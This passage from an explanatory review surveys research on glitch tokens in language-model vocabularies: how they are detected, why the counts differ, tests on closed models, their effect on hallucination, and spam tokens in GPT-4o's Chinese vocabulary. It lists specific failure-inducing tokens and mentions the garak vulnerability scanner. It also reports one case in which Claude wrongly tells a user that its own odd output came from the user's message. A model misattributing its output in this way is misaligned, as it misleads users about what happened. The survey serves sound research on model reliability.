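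GlitchHunter took an average of 73 minutes per model across eight models, compared with about six hours for testing every token. According to Li and colleagues, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, but it found only 63% of those that existed. It can easily miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones, because it discards the whole cluster if its sample doesn't include that token. The method also works only if the bad embeddings have been drawn together, for example by weight decay or the shared push on a single embedding table. Untrained embeddings that keep random values of ordinary length would not be expected to cluster.

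Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every entry v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when the model gives one answer all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. For the three-entry vocabulary used earlier, with probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.5%, entropy is about 0.61 using natural logarithms, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely.

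Computing the entropy of every token would be as slow as testing every token, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from the token t₀ with the shortest embedding and calculates how the entropy would change if that embedding moved slightly. It then uses this gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e(t) − e(t₀))

GlitchMiner estimates entropy with a linear approximation that becomes less accurate farther from the current token, so it searches only among that token's near neighbours. It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, then moves to the one with the highest measured entropy and repeats the process. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

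Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models, allowing each method 2,000 tests per model. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886, and GlitchHunter found 93. The gap between GlitchMiner and the ranking varied widely. In Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking found 186, but in Qwen2.5-7B, GlitchMiner found 1,839 and the ranking found 1,893. *GlitchMiner* (2026), the version for the January 2026 AAAI conference, also claims better accuracy and fewer queries across ten models.

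GlitchHunter's score here is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% that Li and colleagues reported, since 93 out of 2,000 is less than 5%. Wu and colleagues used a stricter definition that excludes tokens the model can repeat but not spell. GlitchHunter also produces a set of tokens rather than a ranking, so it is awkward to judge by its first 2,000. Neither point seems enough to explain such a large difference, so GlitchHunter's accuracy is uncertain.

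GlitchMiner is likely to miss tokens that the model gets wrong with confidence. If a model turns " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" with 95% probability, the entropy is low and the search is unlikely to select the token. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher entropy than normal ones on average in all ten models, but these averages could hide many confident mistakes.

### Testing every entry

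The slow alternative is to test the whole vocabulary. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, which asks a model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Li and colleagues had used the same three tasks to decide which tokens were glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues report that GlitchQuiz detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods.

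In their October 2026 preprint on GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on every entry in ten vocabularies. The model had one attempt at each task, always choosing its most likely token. A repetition had to match exactly, and a token that failed any of the three tasks counted as a glitch token. Testing every entry avoids missing glitch tokens that were ranked poorly, but it takes a lot of computation. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 entries, so it had to produce about 745,000 answers.

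| Model | Entries | Failed at least one task | Failed repetition | Failures on length alone, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.86%) | 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 15,878 (12.38%) | 7.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 31,040 (12.50%) | 7.0% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 (13.20%) | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.75%) | 8.3% | 18.0% |
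| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 (14.20%) | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 20,426 (15.80%) | 8.6% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 22,026 (17.17%) | 9.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 (18.42%) | 9.0% | 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 (19.50%) | 9.6% | 29.5% |

The lowest rate in this table is more than seven times the highest rate that Land and Bartolo found. A large vocabulary doesn't explain the high rates, since Mistral-7B has the highest rate and by far the smallest vocabulary in the table.

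### Why the counts disagree

Several groups have tested roughly the same models, which makes the disagreement easier to examine:

| Model | Probability below 1% in three easy prompts | Failed repetition in three prompts (first 2,000 tests) | Failed any of three tasks (Li and colleagues) | Failed any of three tasks (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 532 | about 2,300 | not tested |
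| Mistral 7B | 53 | 302 | about 1,000 | 6,240 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 8B | 556 | 1,164 | not tested | 22,026 |

The versions of each model differ slightly, but that can't plausibly explain the gap between 53 bad tokens and 6,240. The totals for Li and colleagues are calculated by dividing the number of tokens GlitchHunter found by the share of the total this represented.

The higher counts are higher partly because a token needs to fail only one task to be called faulty. A model doesn't receive letters, so it may use a word correctly and still miscount its characters. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens in Tang and colleagues' set failed only the length task.

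Spelling tests have the same problem. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to spell "hierarchy" with hyphens between the letters, it wrote "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", apparently mixing in the word "hyphens" from the instruction. "Hierarchy" is an ordinary English word that must have appeared very often in GPT-3.5's training data. In another case, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, and Li and colleagues counted the refusal as a glitch, although safety training presumably caused it.

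Tang and colleagues defend the length task because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it. To them, this suggests that the failures have more to do with particular tokens than with a general weakness at counting. But a particular token can fail for reasons other than under-training. A long identifier or a run of fifteen brackets is probably harder to count than "cat", however often the model has seen it.

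The length task explains only part of the gap. If repetition were the only task, between 6.8% and 9.6% of each vocabulary would still fail, far more than Land and Bartolo confirmed in any model. The rest of the gap comes mostly from how strictly each method scores a repetition. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a near-copy 45%. Tang and colleagues record a failure, because the model writes the near-copy. Land and Bartolo would confirm the token as faulty only if the right token's probability were below 1% in all nine positions.

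The two methods also treat incomplete tokens differently. Land and Bartolo exclude them, while Tang and colleagues ask the model to list and count each token's bytes. The model had little reason to learn this task, so these tokens add an unknown number of failures to Tang and colleagues' count.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter nearly as much as the definition. Li and colleagues count a token as faulty if it fails any of the three tasks, and so do Tang and colleagues, yet their totals for Mistral 7B differ by a factor of six. Li and colleagues began the model's answer with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" and gave worked examples for tokens without letters, while the instructions in GlitchPatch are much barer. Using repetition alone, Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 failures in Llama-2-7b-chat, nearly three times as many as Li and colleagues found with all three tasks.

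Li and colleagues also define glitch tokens inconsistently. They collected 7,895 of them from seven models, and say in one place that they identified these with the three tasks and in another that they used only the repetition task.

Land and Bartolo's figures are more useful for identifying which tokens training neglected, though they are best treated as a minimum. Tang and colleagues' figures are more useful to someone who needs a model to copy serial numbers or product codes exactly, because a copying error matters whatever caused it. Nearly all of the tokens in the 12% to 20% are probably ones that the model has learned to some degree but can't reliably copy, spell or count in a single attempt, so that range shouldn't be read as the share of a vocabulary that a model never learned.

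### The same vocabulary in two models

Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B have identical vocabularies of 128,256 entries, so any difference in the number of tokens they fail on must come from the models. The 8B model failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70B model on 15,878, which is 28% fewer.

The breakdown by task shows where the larger model improved:

| Tokens that failed | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Change |
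|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Spelling but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Length only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |

About half of the total improvement comes from tokens that failed only the length task. This suggests that many of the smaller model's length failures come from its weaker grasp of characters rather than from faulty tokens. Results on the repetition task improved much less, possibly because the two models have trouble with many of the same tokens, but the totals don't show how many failed tokens the models share.

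Land and Bartolo's stricter counts also vary between models that share a vocabulary. They confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B but 800 in Gemma 7B, and 306 in Command R but 75 in the larger Command R+. Larger models don't always have fewer confirmed tokens, since Llama 2 70B had 32 and Llama 2 7B had 20.

The lists also differ between models that use the same tokenizer. Li and colleagues found that the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of only 34%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had 1,827 in common, a similarity of 65%. One model's list is therefore a good source of candidates for another model with the same vocabulary, but each candidate still needs testing.

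### What outsiders can check in a closed model

GlitchHunter needs a model's embeddings, GlitchMiner needs its gradients, and Land and Bartolo's scores need its weights. When a company keeps all of these private, outsiders can only send text and read the answers. How much they can learn then depends mainly on whether the company has published the tokenizer.

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so researchers can test every token one by one, as Li and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It takes less work to test only the suspected faulty tokens found in open models that use the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo put such tokens into a Python list named "passwords" and asked each model to place every item on its own line without changing it. They chose this code-editing task because it produced fewer false alarms than other prompts.

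Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". Some models wrote the wrong string and then failed to distinguish it from the original, and others repeated text over and over. For GPT-4o, Land and Bartolo had to look for new tokens that might be faulty by examining its tokenizer directly.

Anthropic released a tokenizer for Claude 2, with a warning that it wasn't accurate for Claude 3. Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", because the shorter token is likely a leftover of merging. Some of these tokens caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. This doesn't rule out glitch tokens in Claude 3, because its tokenizer is different and the tested strings were probably no longer single tokens.

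The same test can reveal which tokenizer a closed model uses. Mistral's "medium" model failed to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This fits evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on tokens that are typically under-trained in the company's own smaller models.

Developers can also test for glitch tokens with garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. One of its tests uses 100 suspected glitch tokens, and a slower one uses the full list. According to garak's documentation, models with the matching tokenizer are unlikely to be able to repeat these tokens. That is too strong as a general rule, because GPT-2 and GPT-J handle " SolidGoldMagikarp" differently.

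When a closed model fails to repeat a token, outsiders can't tell why. The model may never have trained on the token, learned to read it but not to write it, or refused because of what it means. The company may also have placed a filter in front of the model. A correct repetition isn't conclusive either, because a company can patch the strings on a well-known list, as apparently happened with ChatGPT in February 2023, and leave others untouched. Tang and colleagues reported their GlitchQuiz findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which can inspect their own weights and training data to find out why a token fails.

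## Do these tokens cause hallucinations when they appear in a prompt?

Some low-quality tokens do cause hallucinations. In several experiments, a model answered incorrectly about a piece of text, then correctly after researchers split the same text into different tokens, so the original token is the most likely cause. Most of the wrong answers were failed attempts to copy a string, which are hallucinations in the broad sense that the model wrote something the prompt didn't contain. Researchers have much less evidence that faulty tokens lead to false statements about the world.

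### What the wrong answers look like

Li and colleagues sorted the ways in which models go wrong. Their seven models use three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total: 32,000 for Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, 50,257 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and 100,260 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0 and ran each experiment five times. Three of them then classified the wrong answers independently, compared their categories and agreed on five symptoms:

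| Symptom | Example | Share of failed repetitions, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B repeated "wurden" as "werden" | 2% to 27% |
| Incapacity | GPT-4, told to spell a few punctuation marks, replied that the string was empty | 0% to 1% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 repeated " davidjl" as "justice" | 1% to 16% |
| Question repetition | GPT-3.5 answered "BundleOrNil" with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 16% to 28% |
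| Random characters | GPT-4 repeated "]!=" as "]=!=" | 30% to 80% |

Random characters were the most common symptom of failed repetition in all seven models. Li and colleagues use that label only for tokens without letters, so the typical failure was a garbled run of brackets and operators. Confident wrong words such as "justice" were fairly rare, especially in GPT-4, where they made up less than 1% of failed repetitions. In the length task, hallucinatory completions were at 100% in every model, but only because Li and colleagues put every wrong number in that category.

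Glitch tokens also led to longer answers. When Li and colleagues didn't limit the length, the models wrote 199 tokens on average in response to a glitch token and 59 in response to a normal one.

Many of the wrong words are close in meaning to the right ones. "Wurden" and "werden" are forms of the same German verb. Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama, repeated "Longrightarrow" as "consequently". In the typesetting language LaTeX, that command draws the arrow for "implies". GPT-4 turned "NoArgsConstructor" into "NoSuchElementException", another name from Java programming. These models had apparently learned how the tokens are used but had not learned their spelling well enough to reproduce it. Having no usable embedding at all is a different fault, and " davidjl" may be a better example of it, since "justice" has no obvious connection to a Reddit user.

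More recent models make similar mistakes. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) gives six examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters. The model repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc". It gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3 and "ennettuna" as 2, though both have nine letters. It spelled "usztus" as "k-u-t-s-z-t-u-s" and "ispiele" as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e".

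The last answer is less random than it looks, because "ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", German for "examples", and the model seems to have misspelled the English word. Fan and colleagues chose these six cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the model fails. They did count failures in smaller models. Mistral-7B-Instruct failed to repeat 2,539 tokens in version 0.1 and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the improvement to more training data, because they consider glitch tokens essentially untrained. An answer like "e-x-i-m-p-l-e" seems to conflict with that view, since it suggests the model had learned something about the token's meaning.

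### Why a failed repetition isn't enough

A model may fail to repeat a string because the string is hard to copy, or because the model can read the token but not write it. The wording of the prompt also affects the result. A commenter on the catalogue of DeepSeek's odd tokens that Willison recommended noticed that the quotation marks in the usual repetition prompt hide a few glitch tokens.

Bizarre output can also follow a prompt with no faulty token in it. Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch preprint cites Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as evidence that the faulty-token problem persists in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the prompt Hruss describes is "see the below", with nothing below it, and all its words are ordinary. Claude responds with strange text, and if the user asks why, it hallucinates that the text was in the user's own message. Hruss suspects that the model treats the message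 as unfinished and fills in the rest, since "see the math proof below" makes it write a proof.

Retokenization avoids most of these problems. The tokenizer always splits a given string into the same tokens, but a researcher can bypass it and give the model a different sequence of tokens that spells the same characters. A string of n characters can be split in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between characters either has a cut or doesn't. "Fortawesome" has 11 letters, so it can be split in up to 1,024 ways, though the model can only receive splits whose pieces are all in its vocabulary.

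The question, the text and the knowledge needed to answer are then the same in both runs. If the model fails with the usual tokens and succeeds with others, something about the usual tokens caused the failure, rather than the difficulty of the text or the wording of the question.

This still leaves the chance that a new cut helps or hurts any text, faulty token or not. Suppose F is a model's accuracy on prompts with suspect tokens and N is its accuracy on comparable prompts with ordinary ones. The effect of the suspect tokens is then roughly

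effect = (F_new − F_usual) − (N_new − N_usual)

Researchers have mostly reported only the first bracket, so the second has to come from other work.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured what unfamiliar cuts do to ordinary text. They tested three models on 20 benchmarks, with the whole prompt cut at random into smaller pieces than usual, and again with every character as its own token:

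| Model | Performance kept with random cuts | Performance kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting ordinary text into different tokens tends to lower accuracy a little, so the second bracket is usually negative. If splitting a suspect token differently raises accuracy, that is fairly strong evidence that the token was lowering it. The drop from a new split is probably smaller in experiments that split only one token in the prompt differently.

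Tasks that depend on letters are an exception. When Zheng and colleagues split the input into characters, Llama-3.1-8B got better at counting letters in ordinary words (66.5% to 73.5%) and at inventing phrases to fit an acronym (49.7% to 57.4%). Letters are easier to count when the model receives them one by one. So if retokenization helps a model spell a suspect token or give its length, the token may still be normal. Gains in repeating the token or answering questions about it are better evidence that it is faulty.

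If researchers label tokens faulty after one failed attempt, they will also include some borderline tokens that would pass on another try with almost any change to the input. Borderline tokens that happened to pass will likewise fail on another try. When Tang and colleagues blocked merges in Llama-3.1-8B, they repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but also changed the way the tokenizer split many normal words, and about 10,300 tokens that had passed now failed. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, blocking "rastructure" prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", so it split the word into three pieces, which the model mishandled. Since the new splits alone caused even more failures, faulty tokens can't explain all 8,100 repairs.

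The method also suits only models that have had instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Zheng and colleagues found that without it, models couldn't write fluently after a prompt split into single characters. These models seemed to treat the unusual splits as misspellings and imitate them, writing sentences that began "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction-tuned models didn't copy the prompt's style and responded normally.

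### Two good tokens that make a bad pair

Some of the clearest evidence comes from incomplete tokens, which can cause failures even when they are not under-trained. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, looked for pairs of common tokens that almost certainly never appeared together in a model's training data.

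They sorted incomplete tokens into prefixes, which end partway through a character, and suffixes, which begin with the missing bytes. They then joined prefixes and suffixes whose bytes combine into a complete character. In one example, the prefix holds the Japanese characters サー followed by the bytes E3 83, and the suffix holds the byte 9F followed by 能. The three stray bytes make the character ミ, so the pair spells サーミ能. The result is valid text, although neither token can be displayed alone.

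Jang and colleagues turned each pair into text and ran the tokenizer on it, keeping the pair only if they got the same two tokens back, so anyone can produce the pair by typing or pasting the string. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 1,224 incomplete tokens, which form about 71,000 such pairs, and Command-R's has 2,956, which form nearly 1.5 million. They chose pairs whose strings mix writing systems because these were unlikely to occur in training.

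They also wanted to exclude under-training as a cause, so they ranked each vocabulary with embedding measures like those of Land and Bartolo, discarded the less-trained half, and chose up to 100 pairs per model from the rest. Each pair had a control made of two complete tokens ranked just below the originals. If the ranking is right, the control tokens had slightly less training than the tokens under test.

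The four prompts all gave the model a reason to reproduce the phrase. One told it to repeat the phrase exactly, another asked what the phrase meant, a third said that the user had heard about it that day and asked whether the model knew it, and the last presented it among usernames. Jang and colleagues counted a hallucination only if the model failed to reproduce the phrase in all four. They then repeated the test with the same strings cut at the borders between characters, so that サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能:

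| Model | Improbable pairs | Control pairs | Improbable pairs, cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The control pairs are a weak comparison on their own. They match the improbable pairs in training but not in content, and a string of mixed Korean and Russian is probably harder to copy than two common English fragments. The last column avoids this problem by using the same characters as the first, split into different tokens. The new split removed about 90% of the failures in Llama 3.1 and nearly all of them in Mistral-Nemo. As Jang and colleagues point out, it did so even though the tokenizer would never produce these sequences and the model has more tokens to copy correctly.

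Most of the failures in those two models therefore come from how the string is split into tokens. The embeddings suggest that the individual tokens had plenty of training, but the models had too little training on them in combination.

The results for the other models are less clear. Exaone, from the South Korean company LG, still failed on half of its strings with the new cut and on a fifth of the control pairs, so many of the phrases seem to have been too hard for it regardless of the cut. Command-R did slightly worse with the new cut. Of its 100 pairs, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues collected 38 such pairs from Llama 3.1 to test whether the languages were responsible. Llama failed on 32 with the usual cut and 20 with the new one. Since the new cut helped Llama, they concluded that the language combination didn't explain Command-R's result.

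That conclusion may be premature. Llama still failed on 53% of the Hebrew and Korean strings after the new cut, compared with 5% in the main test, so these strings do look much harder. But no Hebrew tokens were in the better-trained half of Llama's vocabulary, so the follow-up used less well-trained tokens than the main test, and poor training could account for some of the difference. Jang and colleagues suggest that the size of Command-R's vocabulary, about twice that of the others, may have affected how well its tokens were trained, but they had no way to test this.

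All of these figures concern copying. Jang and colleagues occasionally saw a model confidently explain a term that almost certainly doesn't exist, but they couldn't score such answers systematically because the strings covered many languages they couldn't read, and because models often explain ordinary words in less common languages incorrectly too.

### Names, sentences and code

Tang and colleagues come closer to ordinary use in their GlitchPatch preprint. The "fortawesome" error mentioned earlier is a false statement, not just a failed copy. Fort Awesome is the name under which the makers of Font Awesome, a library of icons for websites, publish their code, and programmers meet it as a single lower-case word in the names of software packages. Three versions of the input are worth comparing:

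| Text in the prompt | What the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "fortawesome" | One glitch token | A game about building forts |
| "fort awesome" | Ordinary tokens | A library of icons |
| "fortawesome" | Ordinary tokens, after retokenization | A relevant answer again |

The first two rows suggest that the token is at fault but don't prove it, since the added space changes the text. The model might have seen the spaced version more often in connection with icons. The third row has the same text as the first, so only the tokens can explain the change.

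In an older example from Li and colleagues, text-davinci-003 correctly described the games studio Nitrome when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When they removed the space before the name, the prompt contained the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. The token is probably responsible here too, but nobody tested the model on the same letters split into different tokens.

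Tang and colleagues then tested the idea on a larger scale. They drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from the full list for each of five models and used them in three tasks. In the first, the model had to answer a question about an entity whose name contained the token, and another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answer was factually relevant to that entity. In the second, the model had to copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly. In the third, it had to complete a piece of code that used the token as a variable or function name.

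With the usual tokens, the models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the sampled tokens, from 67.4% in Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% in Gemma-4-E4B. Tang and colleagues then retokenized the glitch tokens, using cuts that they had selected for each token by testing several candidates beforehand:

| Task | Accuracy with the usual tokens | Accuracy after retokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a named entity | 43.7% | 69.3% |
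| Copying a sentence | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Using a code identifier | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 67.8% |

Accuracy rose on every task in every model. The gain on questions about entities is the most relevant to hallucination, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the string and seeing its letters helps little. The gain on code also reflects more than spelling, since the model has to use the name correctly in a function.

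The failures also seem to cluster on particular tokens. If success on each task were independent of the others, about 9% of tokens would pass all three (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526), but 29.3% did. A token that passes one task is therefore more likely to pass the others. Defective tokens could explain this pattern, but so could long or obscure strings, which would be harder in every task.

The preprint gives no accuracy for ordinary tokens on these three tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the original error rate is unusual. A model might fail a question about an obscure software package even if the package's name were made of the best-trained tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra judged only whether an answer was relevant to the right entity, so an answer about Font Awesome with invented dates or features could still pass. Human reviewers checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge on 94% of them. Tang and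 colleagues selected the tokens with a test they had devised, and no other group has yet repeated the experiment.

Retokenization lowered the mean error rate from 54.8% to 32.2%, removing about two fifths of the errors. This is a reasonable estimate of the share caused by the original tokens, if the selected cuts would have made little difference to ordinary strings. The remaining errors may have other causes, or may come from tokens that the new cuts failed to repair.

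A second experiment directly measures how much glitch tokens impair a model's reading. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote passages of about 200 tokens, each with one glitch token in its first half, for 1,000 glitch tokens in each of ten models. Tang and colleagues gave each model its passages with and without retokenization and compared its loss on the 32 tokens right after the glitch token. Those 32 tokens were identical in both runs, and the model didn't have to write the glitch token, so a difference in loss couldn't be due to easier tokens or an inability to produce the string.

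The loss on those tokens fell by 3.8% on average, and by 3.1% to 4.5% in individual models. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 20%, its loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, and a 3.8% reduction raises the probability to about 21.3%. The following text became slightly more predictable, as one would expect if the model could now use the word's meaning. The effect is small, presumably because most of the next 32 tokens depend little on any single word.

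The damage seems to stay close to the token. In another test, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into sentences of 40 to 60 tokens and asked three models about something else in the sentence. The models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly with the usual tokens and 89.3% after retokenization. Out of 1,500 answers, six changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. If the glitch tokens had confused the models about the whole sentence, retokenization should have raised the score. A model can therefore misdescribe a product because the product's name contains a glitch token, yet still be able to say where the product was sold.

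### When a different cut doesn't help

Retokenization leaves many glitch tokens unrepaired, and how many depends on how the new split is chosen. Tang and colleagues tested several fixed splitting rules on three models. Undoing the last merge repaired 38% to 44% of glitch tokens, and splitting them into single characters or bytes repaired 48% to 54%. Searching for a suitable split for each token repaired 85% to 89%.

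The higher figure matters more for finding the cause. If even one cut lets a model handle the text reliably, the text was within its abilities. Trying many cuts could produce a success by luck, so Tang and colleagues tested the chosen cut on prompts they hadn't used to choose it. Easier access to letters doesn't explain most of the repairs either. Among tokens that models had failed to repeat correctly, the repair rate still averaged 82% across ten models.

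With the same search, the models still got about a third of the answers wrong on the three practical tasks, partly because Tang and colleagues had no replacement for 10% to 22% of the sampled tokens, depending on the model. Even if the models had failed every task with those tokens, at least a tenth of all answers would still be wrong after the original token was replaced with smaller ones. In those cases, the model may know nothing about the entity, the smaller tokens may be individually common but unfamiliar as a sequence, or the task may be too hard for that model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations without matching results for ordinary strings.

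Language may be another reason. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the work of Zheng and colleagues to 27 languages and six tasks. Splitting text into tokens at random lowered performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Performance fell less in English than in many other languages, and it fell most in languages where the tokenizer already splits words into many pieces. When every character was its own token, Llama's performance fell by 41%.

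Many suspicious tokens are pieces of non-English words, such as "ispiele". If splitting the prompt differently removes a faulty token but produces pieces that are also difficult for the model to read, the two effects can cancel out and make the token seem harmless. Ghosh and Jyothi resplit almost the entire prompt, so their losses overstate the harm from splitting one token. Even so, a failure to improve is weaker evidence that a token is harmless in Korean or Hebrew than in English, and this might partly explain what happened with Command-R.

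Of the 29,451 glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found in Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 can't be tested with this method because they are single bytes or other units too short to divide into pieces that the model handles normally. To learn whether one of these tokens causes a failure, researchers would have to change the model's embedding for it or retrain the model with more examples of it.

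## What do the spam and pornography tokens in GPT vocabularies show?

The spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary show that OpenAI built the tokenizer from Chinese text full of repeated advertisements. They are weaker evidence about the model's own training data, because developers often filter their data again after building the vocabulary. GPT-4o mishandles about half of these tokens.

### The hundred longest Chinese tokens

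OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4 had. It needs fewer tokens for text in languages other than English, which makes that text cheaper to process. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, posted a list of the tokenizer's 100 longest Chinese tokens online. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reported that only three were common in everyday conversation and that all the others related to gambling or pornography. The longest meant roughly "free Japanese porn video to watch".

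A follow-up article from the magazine, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), put the number of spam phrases at more than 90. This figure is probably more accurate, because the vocabulary's few other long Chinese tokens include political phrases such as "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which are neither small talk nor spam. The longest Chinese tokens in the older vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were ordinary terms like "life cycles". OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions.

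Spammers often plant advertisements on unrelated websites so that search engines will index the advertisements. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health site that listed a Chinese pornography site. The pornography site's name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. A crawl of respectable websites can therefore pick up a lot of spam.

Chinese is also unusually prone to this because it is written without spaces between words. Tokenizers normally split text at spaces before merging, so the English phrase "watch free videos" can't become one token however often it occurs, but BPE can merge a whole Chinese slogan if enough pages repeat it. The longest Hindi and Bengali tokens looked like news vocabulary. One user reported gambling and pornography in the Korean tokens too, but a commenter on Language Log found that the longest ones were mostly common verbs with formal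 endings and English loanwords.

The 100 longest tokens are a poor sample of the vocabulary and an even poorer guide to the training data. Language Log's post took the figure to mean that spam made up 90% of the language used to train the model, and commenters objected. Ninety tokens are less than 0.05% of GPT-4o's vocabulary, and each takes up one entry however much text it covers. Spammers repeat long phrases word for word, and this repetition produces long tokens.

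The magazine's follow-up warned that the pollution could worsen hallucinations, poor performance and misuse, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 729* repeats the warning. At the time, there was little evidence to test this against. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had asked GPT-4o to translate some of the long tokens, and it translated words that weren't in his prompt. He also reported getting disallowed answers, but didn't publish those trials.

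### Sorting the vocabulary by hand

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, covers nearly 4,000 tokens, rather than the earlier list of 100. Twelve native speakers, six of them with doctorates in fields from Chinese linguistics to computer science, labelled each token with the help of Google results, because many phrases look harmless. For example, "青青草" literally means "green grass" but is also the name of a well-known pornographic app.

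The team sorted polluted tokens into five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Adult content | "青青草" ("green grass") |
| Online gambling | "菲律宾申博", a betting site aimed at Chinese users |
| Online games | "传奇私服", unlicensed servers for the game *Legend* |
| Online video | "在线观看" ("watch online") |
| Anomalous | "给主人留下些什么吧" ("leave something for the master") |

The abstract states that more than 23% of GPT's Chinese tokens with more than two characters are pornography or gambling. The paper's own tables don't support that wording. The 23% matches a different count, which includes two-character tokens and all five categories:

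| Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary | Number | Polluted, all categories | Pornography or gambling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more characters | 3,920 | 912 (23.3%) | 799 (20.4%) |
| More than two characters | about 1,660 | 773 (46.6%) | 678 (40.9%) |

About 41% of the tokens that the abstract describes are therefore polluted, which is higher than the headline figure. Subtracting one row from the other shows that about 6% of the two-character tokens are polluted, compared with 47% of the longer ones. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, so repeated slogans are found mainly among the longer tokens.

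To check other models, the Tsinghua team fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, a Chinese open model, on the human labels. This detector receives a token along with its top ten Google results and chooses a category. The paper gives no accuracy for it. Altogether the comparison covers about two dozen models, but they share only nine vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of Chinese tokens over two characters | Pornography or gambling |
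|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% | 678 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 8 |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | 14 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | 6 |
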